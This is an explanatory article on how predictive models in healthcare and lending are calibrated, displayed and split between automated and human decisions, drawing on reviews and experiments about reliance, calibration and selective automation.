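# Presenting model predictions in healthcare and finance so that people can rely on them safely

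## What a model shows, who reads it and how mistakes arise

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about one case from patterns in many earlier cases. Hospitals use these models to estimate whether an X-ray shows a fracture, or whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lenders use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and investors use them to estimate how much a pool of loans will lose. Each estimate is a *prediction*, such as an 8% chance that a loan will default. Software can display it as a diagnosis, a probability, a coloured risk band or a recommended action.

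The *user* is the person who sees the prediction and uses it to make a decision, such as a radiologist looking at a marked scan. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about, in this case the patient. One person can be both, such as someone who reads his own heart-disease risk in an app and decides whether to see a doctor. In lending they are usually different people, and the borrower often learns only the outcome.

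### From the output to the decision

Suppose a hospital connects a sepsis model to its electronic health record (the figures here are invented). The model takes in a patient's temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and latest blood tests and returns a probability of 0.32. The hospital has set the software to raise an alert above 0.30, so a doctor who opens the record sees a banner reading "possible sepsis". Unless the software also displays the probability, she cannot tell a 0.32 from a 0.95. She examines the patient and either starts the sepsis protocol or dismisses the alert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes a real system of this sort. The system's evaluators measured what happened after alerts: how many led to action, whether staff completed the screening and began the protocol, and the risk-adjusted death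 rate from sepsis.

Something can go wrong at each stage. A blood result may be missing or hours old. The predicted probability may be too high for this hospital's patients, a failure of calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies). A low threshold may produce so many false alarms that staff stop reading them. The banner may not show how close the probability was to the threshold. The doctor may misjudge what she sees at the bedside. Only this last error is the doctor's, yet thirteen of the papers that Strong and colleagues reviewed hold the clinician responsible for the decision. Two add that vendors, developers and the people who design the workflow now influence it too.

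A loan application follows a similar path but involves fewer people. The applicant enters her income and the purpose of the loan, and the lender pulls her credit file. The model returns a probability of default, say 8%. The lender's rules compare that figure with a cut-off and also convert it into an interest rate, so one number can determine both whether she gets the loan and what she pays. Economic conditions unrelated to her can also affect the decision. Upstart (2026), an American company that supplies lending models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, estimates how much the state of the economy is raising credit losses and uses that estimate in pricing and approving new loans. On 3 November 2026 its index stood at 1.53, meaning it estimated that losses were about 53% higher than they would be in a normal economy. A loan officer in a branch might see the 8% beside the file and ask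 for more documents, but it is common for nobody to review an online application.

Predictions can also fail even when everyone who reads them acts sensibly. In an amended filing for the second quarter of 2026, Upstart forecast that several groups of its personal loans, including those made between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, would miss their target returns. The holders of those loans bear the shortfall, and changing how loan officers saw the predictions would not have prevented it.

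### What each reader knows that the model does not

People other than doctors also read medical predictions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) collected 82 user studies, which could involve professionals, patients, or healthy people checking their risk of a disease. Readers often know things that may be missing from the model's inputs. A doctor can see that a patient looks worse than her blood tests suggest, and the patient knows that she stopped taking her tablets two weeks ago. In finance, a loan officer may have learned that a gap in earnings was parental leave, the borrower knows that she is about to change jobs, and an investor knows when he will need his money back.

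Since around the start of 2026, Utah has run a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the program reviews the patient's prescription history and asks clinical questions, but physician groups fear that it will miss subtle cues or drug interactions that a doctor would catch. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. They judged the advantages of access by comparison with the information that prescribers across the country ordinarily have when they renew a drug. This is a fairer comparison than one with an ideal doctor who has a complete file.

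Private knowledge is a good reason to depart from a prediction only if it is relevant to the outcome and the model has not already used it. If the model already uses age, a doctor who raises her estimate above the model's because the patient is 80 counts age twice. To avoid this, she has to know which inputs the model uses, and many displays do not list them.

### Reliance and trust

*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong prediction, as when a radiologist clears a scan that shows a visible fracture because the software marked it normal. *Under-reliance* means rejecting a correct prediction, as when a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert as another false alarm. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a loan officer might accept a sound score for one applicant but reject another applicant's score because the software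 computed it from a stranger's credit file. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated suggestions without checking them enough. A pharmacist with this bias might routinely confirm the suggested dose without opening the chart. The habit does no visible harm while the suggestions are right, so it can grow for months before it leads to over-reliance.

These definitions classify a decision by how the case turned out, which the user could not know when deciding. A doctor who follows trustworthy 90% predictions will be wrong about one time in ten, and each of those cases counts as over-reliance even though she acted reasonably. The terms are therefore more useful for describing a user's record over many cases than for blaming anyone for a single case.

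Trust is an attitude, while reliance is an act. Strong and colleagues define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty, given what one expects of the system. A doctor may rate a tool highly in a questionnaire but regularly override it, while another may distrust it but follow it because she is busy. Of the 140 studies in the review, 57 measured trust. Forty-one of those asked people to report it themselves, 17 observed behaviour, and only six compared trust or reliance with whether the model was right. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies of clinicians, found that initial attitudes to AI were associated with the rate at which clinicians accepted its recommendations in ten of eleven studies. None of the eleven tested whether those attitudes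 led to better decisions.

### Why an accurate model does not guarantee good decisions

The reason is partly arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no task on which the model is right with frequency $a$. Let $f$ be the share of its right predictions that the user follows, and $c$ the share of its wrong predictions that the user rejects. The accuracy of the two together is

$$a f + (1-a)\,c$$

and it exceeds the model's own accuracy only if $(1-a)\,c > a\,(1-f)$, that is, if the errors the user catches outnumber the right answers she throws away. With a model that is right in 90 cases out of 100, a user who follows 90% of its right predictions and catches half of its mistakes loses nine correct answers and gains five. The pair scores 86. To break even while rejecting one right answer in ten, she would have to catch nine of the ten mistakes. The better the model, the fewer errors there are to catch and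 the more each needless override costs.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

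Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments show the split. Both used the same interface and a model that was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, which was below the model's own accuracy. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at sensing when to overrule the model. This hypothesis fits the arithmetic, since skill of that kind raises both $f$ and $c$.

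Most of those systems are now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Outcomes were better where people and AI split the work into separate sub-tasks. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage. The synthesis excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are still the more relevant evidence for a default score or a sepsis alert.

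Neither result is a case for removing the person, because the losses were measured almost entirely in one arrangement. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten gave participants the right answer after each case. A typical participant did about 30 cases in one session. Studies with feedback tended to show better combined results, but the difference is uncertain and no study deliberately varied feedback. Feedback is also scarce outside the laboratory. For example, a lender waits months or years to see a default and never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

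### What is known about clinicians

Strong and colleagues report positive findings in 121 of the 140 healthcare studies they reviewed, about 86%. This is compatible with the losses above because the two figures measure different things. A "positive" finding could be higher accuracy, faster work or just acceptance by staff, usually compared with clinicians working without AI and often in controlled settings. Strong and colleagues warn against reading the 86% as an estimate of effect.

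The review by Jackson and colleagues covered 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that tested this. In two studies, specialists followed wrong advice less often than less expert colleagues did. But specialists tend to accept less advice of any kind, so they also have less to gain from good advice. Six studies found larger improvements among non-experts, two found larger improvements among experts, and nine found little difference. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in data from 52 clinical studies that juniors benefited more than seniors. They also found that teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

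Under-reliance is discussed less than over-reliance. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot outperformed physicians at diagnostic reasoning, yet giving physicians access to it did not improve their scores. They also cite hospital trials in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes stayed the same. There is still little data on doctors working with language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. The two on diagnostic accuracy gave a pooled ratio of 1.59 in favour of assisted doctors, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with great harm or great benefit. Only two of the 45 studies in the Jackson review took place in working clinics, so we know little about how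 clinicians behave over months of real use.

### Degrees of delegation

*Delegation* means letting the model's output settle a decision, or part of one, without a person judging the case afresh, as when a lender's software funds a loan that nobody has reviewed. The degree of delegation varies in practice. At the lowest degree, the model only advises and a person judges every case. Software that looks for bleeding in brain scans is used this way when it serves as a second reader beside a radiologist. Upstart's economic index is also advice. Investors can use it to see the risk assumptions behind new loans and then make their own decisions.

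In more automated systems, the model drafts a decision that a person must approve. The Utah pilot began this way, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness, because a reviewer with automation bias would agree too. In lending, Upstart reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by the company. Staff have some role in the rest, but Upstart does not specify whether they re-examine the risk estimate or only check a document.

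In the most automated systems, the output becomes an action with no review. Upstart counted 574,089 loans in the third quarter of 2026, so at the stated rate more than half a million went through in three months without its staff. Under the Utah pilot's design, once 250 renewals in a medication class have been reviewed, the software sends prescriptions in that class straight to the pharmacy and escalates only uncertain cases. Doctors were still reviewing renewals when the five-month results came out. Bruce (2026) reported in October, in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, that the state's experiment had since grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

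Triage software is easy to misplace on this scale. When a program moves suspected strokes to the top of a worklist, patients at the bottom wait longer without any person having decided that they should. The program still seems only to advise, because a doctor reads every scan.

An institution that wants people to rely on predictions safely has to take several steps, roughly in this order. It checks that the probabilities are sound, then decides which cases the model may settle and which go to a person. It chooses how to display risk and uncertainty, decides whether an explanation will help, and checks any explanation that a language model writes. It orders the work so that users examine the case as well as the output, adapts what it tells borrowers and investors, and establishes what it must disclose by law. It then tests the whole arrangement with the people who will use it, and monitors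 their decisions after launch before delegating more to the model.

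## Checking that the probability can be trusted

A hospital or lender should compare a model's past probabilities with what actually happened before showing anyone new ones. Suppose that missing a case of sepsis does nine times as much harm as treating a patient who does not have it. A doctor should then treat whenever the probability is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harms of treating and not treating are equal. If the model gives a probability of 15% for a group of patients of whom only 5% have sepsis, a doctor who follows this rule correctly will treat all of them, even though the true rate is below the threshold.

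Let $Y$ be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and let $\hat p$ be the model's probability. The model is calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat p = b) = b$$

for every value $b$ that it returns. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain why users benefit: someone who weighs the two kinds of error differently from the model's developers can still apply her own threshold. But calibration does not make a model informative. If 20% of patients have a disease, a model that returns 20% for every patient is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell any two of them apart. Developers therefore have to check discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to the cases that turn out to have the outcome, as well.

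Many models are not calibrated when training ends. A typical neural network rescales its final outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which makes them look like probabilities. Hullman and colleagues note that this rescaling does not make them match observed frequencies.

### Reading a reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, a developer sorts past cases into bins by predicted probability. For each bin, she plots the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that had the outcome on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the predictions were too high, and points above it mean they were too low.

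Suppose the model scored 200 cases at 80% and 130 of them (65%) had the outcome. The point lies 15 percentage points below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident by that amount. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval around 65% runs from about 58% to 72%, which excludes 80%. With only 20 cases and 13 outcomes, the interval would run from about 44% to 86%, which includes 80%, so the same gap could be due to chance.

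Expected calibration error summarizes the diagram as the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each. This average can hide a serious fault. If those 200 cases are a tenth of all cases and the rest are perfect, the error is only 0.015, yet every patient who scored 80% received a figure that was 15 points too high. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting the plot together with several summary measures and their confidence intervals. One such measure is the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, here 130 to 160, or 0.81. The paper advises against the once-common Hosmer-Lemeshow test because its p-value depends on sample size and arbitrary grouping and does not measure how large the error is.

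### Recalibration on held-out data

A developer can often repair miscalibration without retraining the model. She fits a function that converts each raw score into the frequency observed among cases with that score, so that 80% in the example becomes about 65%. She needs to fit it on cases the model did not see in training, because a model usually looks better on its training cases than it is, and a function fitted to them would correct too little. She then needs a third set of cases to check the result.

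The methods differ in how flexibly they can adjust the scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Temperature scaling uses one number to make all the predictions more or less extreme. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls, so it can correct more kinds of error but is more likely to fit noise when data are scarce. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, applied isotonic regression to a model of rainfall and a model of loan default. Expected calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Accuracy rose only from 79.5% to 79.7% for rain and from 80.5% to 80.6% for loans, so recalibration made the probabilities match outcomes more closely without making either model much better at telling cases apart.

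### Errors that an average hides

If a lender's model gives 200 applicants a 10% chance of default and 20 of them default, the point sits on the diagonal of the calibration plot. But if 5 of the 100 salaried applicants default and 15 of the 100 self-employed applicants do, the 10% estimate is wrong for both groups. The lender then charges salaried borrowers too much interest and self-employed borrowers too little.

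*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes four levels of calibration. The lowest requires only that the average prediction match the average outcome. The next also requires the right overall spread of predictions. Moderate calibration requires the observed frequency to match the prediction at every predicted value, and strong calibration requires this for every combination of patient characteristics. According to the review, several studies gave evidence for the lowest level but described it in terms that belong to a higher one. The review also states that moderate calibration guarantees non-harmful decisions, but this can be true only on average. The lender's score, for example, is moderately calibrated at 10% and still misprices both groups.

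Developers can check calibration in the groups they know about. The guidance on clinical models recommends reporting results separately for key subgroups, such as ethnic groups and regions. Developers can also use multicalibration, which repeatedly adjusts the predictions until they are calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. Both methods need a lot of data. A hospital with only 40 patients from one region cannot learn much about how well the model is calibrated for them, and it should tell users so.

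### When the base rate changes

A model that is well calibrated in one place can be badly wrong in another where the outcome is rarer. Suppose developers calibrate a model in a clinic where 20% of patients have a disease, and a screening programme where 5% have it then adopts the model. If the model gives someone in the programme a 50% probability of disease, that figure already includes the clinic's base rate. To correct it, the programme has to separate the base rate from the evidence about this person.

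1. In the clinic, the odds of disease before any evidence are 20 to 80, or 1/4.
2. A score of 50% means odds of 1. The evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by 4.
3. In the screening programme, the starting odds are 5 to 95, or 1/19.
4. The same evidence raises them to 4/19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the old base rate, $\pi'$ the new one and $p$ the original score, the corrected score $p'$ satisfies

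$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

This adjustment adds the same constant, here −1.56, to the log-odds of every score. A score of 90% becomes about 65%, and the ranking of patients stays the same.

The calculation assumes that the evidence remains equally strong. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes this condition as the disease becoming more or less common but still producing the same signs. Screening may well violate the condition, since it tends to find earlier and milder disease with fainter signs. The evidence would then no longer multiply the odds by 4, and the 17% figure would be wrong too.

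A hospital can estimate the constant directly from local outcomes. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chose the constant that made the average corrected score equal the observed rate in a local sample, then froze it and tested the system on other patients. To calibrate two-year risks this way, a hospital has to wait two years for outcomes or use old records. A single constant also can't correct for a change in how strongly the evidence predicts the outcome. Temperature scaling alone can't replace the correction. In 30 medical imaging tasks, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that it left errors after the base rate changed, while recalibration weighted to the new rate worked.

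Developers sometimes make a model's probabilities too high by rebalancing the training data so that a rare outcome makes up half the cases. If the true rate is 5%, a raw score of 50% from such a model corresponds to a risk of 5%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that rebalancing made logistic regression, a standard statistical model, strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome and did not make it better at distinguishing cases with the outcome from cases without it. A doctor who relied on an inflated cancer risk might refer a patient for specialised surgery too quickly.

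*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) examined how imbalanced training data affects users. Forty-six people in the United Kingdom judged whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, after reading that colds are very common and dengue is very rare in Europe. Each person judged 60 cases with each of two models. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, the other on data that were about 90% dengue. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the model's and could then revise theirs. The researchers picked cases so that each model was right exactly half the time, so the models differed in their pattern of errors but not in their accuracy on the cases shown.

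When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, participants switched 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the unbalanced one. They were also better at resisting the unbalanced model's mistakes, keeping a correct first answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced model. Many had apparently noticed the unbalanced model's bias and stopped following its suggestions, but the bias still affected their answers. After they saw its suggestion, their odds of choosing dengue over a cold rose by more than half, whereas with the balanced model they fell by about a fifth. Over the 60 cases with the unbalanced model, participants also increasingly chose dengue before seeing any suggestion.

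A real tool that was wrong half the time would not stay in use for long. The balanced set contained about as many dengue cases as colds, contradicting the base rates participants had read. The experiment shows that users can adopt a model's skew even while distrusting it. Because the tool displayed a diagnosis without a probability, the experiment does not show whether a corrected probability would have prevented this.

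### Whether calibration changes decisions

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of a system that helped people recognise cities from photographs, with 42 people using each. All three were 70% accurate, but their displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% and 80%. The system's help raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence was calibrated, 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. Overstated confidence increased over-reliance from 28% to 41%, and understated confidence increased under-reliance from 73% to 83%. Only about a quarter of the people who used a miscalibrated version noticed the mismatch.

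Warning people about the miscalibration did not solve the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed the miscalibration and gave feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised it, but they also lost trust in the suggestions. Over-reliance on the overconfident system fell, but under-reliance rose, and final accuracy did not improve significantly. To correct for a known bias, people need to know how far to adjust, and they can't work that out from being told only that a system is overconfident.

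Nizri and colleagues tested whether recalibrating a real model makes a difference. In the rain experiment, 150 people saw a forecast and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people played loan officers. They read a file and rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the model's probability of repayment and could change their rating. They received small bonuses and penalties depending on the result. Everyone judged 20 cases and saw the true outcome after each one. One group saw the raw probabilities, another saw the recalibrated ones, and two more saw versions of these that the researchers had adjusted using prospect theory. A fifth group saw probabilities unrelated to the outcomes.

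Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised, holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones when they choose. The usual formula for the weight is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, which the researchers took from an earlier survey of Americans, the curve implies that people treat a displayed 90% as if it were about 79%. The researchers approximately reversed the curve so that people would treat the displayed number as if it were the calibrated probability. An exact reversal would display a calibrated 90% as 97%.

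Recalibration alone barely changed how closely people's ratings followed the predictions. The correlation rose marginally for rain and fell slightly for loans. Adding the prospect-theory adjustment to the calibrated model raised the correlation significantly in both experiments. People reported about the same trust in every version except the random one.

This is weak evidence that calibration does not matter, because the raw models were off by only six to nine points on average and each version had just 30 or 35 users. Correlation is also a poor way to detect miscalibration, because it would still be perfect if every probability were ten points too high and people followed the numbers exactly. For the same reason, the higher correlation with adjusted numbers does not show that people made better loans. Li and colleagues measured accuracy directly and varied confidence more cleanly, so their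 result deserves more weight.

Users might also learn to correct a miscalibrated display themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score was informative. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether the AI was right, which it was half the time.

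| Displayed confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence scores that were uniformly too high or too low about as well as they learned to use standard scores. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of the group that saw them never learned the pattern, compared with less than 15% of each other group. Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people adjust their general trust and the weight they give to differences in confidence according to how surprising each outcome is.

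The task was much easier than those in a clinic or a bank. Someone who had worked out the pattern could have judged 97% of cases correctly, and on the distributions that Li and Steyvers describe, an AI showing 70% in the standard condition was right more than 99% of the time. Participants also had no judgement of their own to rely on instead. Lenders get much slower feedback than the participants did, so they should not expect their staff to correct the probabilities.

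Even a perfectly calibrated probability can be hard to use when the user knows something that the model does not take into account. For example, a doctor may know that her patient has stopped taking his tablets, which puts him in a subgroup that the model cannot identify. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) studied this problem using a card game with 703 players. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. For three groups of about 100 players, the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers influenced which cards the players saw. In the worst case, for any given AI probability, the more red cards a player saw, the fewer the pile contained. Players were therefore misled when they sensibly combined the AI's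 probability with the cards they had seen.

When players' first guess was the worse bet, those whose impressions fitted better with the AI's probabilities switched to the better bet at least 15 percentage points more often. The researchers also recalibrated the AI's probabilities for the group with the poorest fit, using the confidence that other players had reported in the same situation. This helped by only about two points. A hospital could try the same by recording doctors' own estimates before they see the model's, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a large gain.

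### Distorting the number to improve decisions

When people misuse accurate probabilities, showing them inaccurate ones may lead to better decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) modelled how people respond to advice and used the model to make the displayed confidence more extreme, without changing the recommended answer. In a test with British participants on two tasks, recognising art periods and cities, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the exaggerated confidence than with the original. The researchers acknowledge that their display can mislead users, and they do not propose it for practical use.

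Exaggerating the model's confidence helped because the advice on these two tasks was about 90% accurate and people alone were right only 64% to 71% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow the advice more would have improved their accuracy. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and it could do harm where the user is more accurate than the model. It may also stop working, because participants in *Learning to Trust* learned within 50 trials to discount inflated confidence.

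Showing trainees probabilities that are too cautious may improve their own calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices, who estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They practised with a model that was 94% accurate and then worked without it. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its classifications. Only the first group became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Its members became less certain in general but no better at recognising which cells were difficult. The paper states that this does not justify covertly misreporting a model's uncertainty, and that the calibrated probability should remain available.

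Kahneman and Tversky's curve describes the weight that people give a probability when they choose, which is different from what they believe. A patient may understand that an operation succeeds nine times in ten and still be wary of it. The best defence of distorting the displayed probability is that, if people treat 90% as though it were 79%, showing 97% might leave them with the right impression. But showing this patient 97% would override her caution and give her false information, because she would expect three failures in a hundred operations when there are ten.

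A probability tuned for one user also reaches others, such as a second doctor with a different threshold or an auditor checking the model against outcomes. Institutions should therefore show the calibrated probability and, if users misread it, change the format or the training. If a training exercise needs altered probabilities, trainees should be told about the changes and be able to see the originals.

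## Deciding which cases the model decides and which a person decides

Once a lender has calibrated probabilities, it can turn them into decisions by putting a price on each kind of mistake. Suppose a default costs the lender $5,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs it $1,000 in lost profit. If an applicant's probability of default is *p*, approving her has an expected cost of 5,000*p* dollars and refusing her has an expected cost of 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars. The lender should refuse her when refusal is cheaper:

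$$1000(1-p) < 5000p, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{1}{6}.$$

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any yes-or-no decision. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive, such as refusing a good borrower or treating a healthy patient. Let $c_{FN}$ be the cost of a false negative, such as lending to someone who defaults or missing a disease. The institution should act (refuse, treat or investigate) when

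$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

The threshold depends only on how harmful a false alarm is relative to a missed case. A lender can estimate this ratio from its accounts, but a hospital will find it harder to put a figure on a missed diagnosis. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, inferred the ratio by comparing radiologists' probability estimates for a condition with their decisions about follow-up. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which implies a threshold of one third. This ratio reflects how doctors already decide, so a hospital that adopts it as policy also adopts any mistakes in how they weigh the two errors.

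### When a review is worth paying for

The threshold determines which decision to make but not who should make it. Suppose a lender has 600 loan applications, all with a default risk below the threshold and with an average risk of 2%. If software approves them all, the lender can expect 12 defaults and a loss of $60,000. Paying a loan officer $30 to review each one would cost $18,000. Review is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents losses greater than $18,000 plus the profit from good borrowers whom the officer turns away. An officer who caught half of the defaulters would save $30,000. But if she also refused 12 of the 588 good borrowers, about 2% of them, the lender would lose $12,000 of profit and only break even on the review.

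The lender may do better by reviewing some of the applications. Suppose 100 of them carry a 10% risk and the other 500 carry a 0.4% risk, so the average is still 2%. The riskier 100 contain 10 of the 12 expected defaults, and reviewing only those costs $3,000.

Reviews can save the most money when the default risk is near the threshold. On each application, a perfect reviewer could save at most the expected cost of the best automatic decision. That cost is $100 at a default risk of 2% and $750 at 15%, and it peaks at $833 at the threshold of one sixth. Above the threshold, the software would refuse the application, and the expected cost falls to $500 at 50% and $50 at 95%. If real officers remove a fifth of this cost, a $30 review pays for itself when the risk is between 3% and 85%. The lender could then approve applications automatically below 3%, refuse them automatically above 85% and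 send the rest to an officer. Letting the model decide the cases where it is reliable and sending the rest to a person is called *selective automation*.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that officers remove a fifth of the cost at every level of risk. The reduction may depend on the prediction they see, how carefully they review the case and what else they know, so the lender has to measure it.

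### Measuring what a person adds to a prediction

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) offers a method for choosing which cases to automate. The institution shows people calibrated predictions on a sample of cases and records $V(x)$, the share they decide correctly at each displayed probability $x$. Someone who always follows the prediction is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$, so a displayed 80% and a displayed 20% both give 80% accuracy. If the aim is to minimize errors, the institution should automate the cases where $\max(x, 1-x)$ is higher than $V(x)$ and send the others to people.

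The curve $V$ is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the designer needs no other information about how people think. Combined with how often the model returns each probability, it predicts the accuracy of any policy, including untried ones. It also shows whether hiding part of the prediction would help. If $V$ curves upwards, people who see 40% on one case and 60% on another will on average do at least as well as people who see 50% on both, so hiding the difference gains nothing. If $V$ curves downwards somewhere, perhaps because people stop examining the case when the model seems sure, hiding some detail can improve their decisions.

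The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That assumption would fail if people responded to the wording of the display, or if the model and the person tended to be less accurate on the same cases.

A person who combined her own information perfectly with the prediction would never do worse than the prediction, since she could always copy it. If time is not a constraint, automation can therefore improve accuracy only where people use the prediction badly. Agarwal and his co-authors tested whether people use predictions badly in an online fact-checking task. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a recalibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and they could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20.

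Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the model's predictions. They did much better than the model when the displayed probability was 50%, getting 62% right, but worse whenever it was below 33% or above 69%. The researchers used these results to design several policies and tested them that September on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements.

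| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three risk levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest without predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% |

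The predictions came within 1.6 points of the results in every case, which is good support for the method. Selective automation did better than giving everyone predictions on every case, and 1.6 points better than the model alone. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing predictions on the cases that went to people added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The model was unsure about those cases, so its predictions contained little useful information.

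People responded too little to confident predictions, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Participants spent about 40% less time on statements the model confidently predicted were true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true, but the reduced effort lowered their accuracy only slightly.

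With a better model, people have less to add. The researchers recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with Sol's predictions in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels, so a gain of 0.3 percentage points means little.

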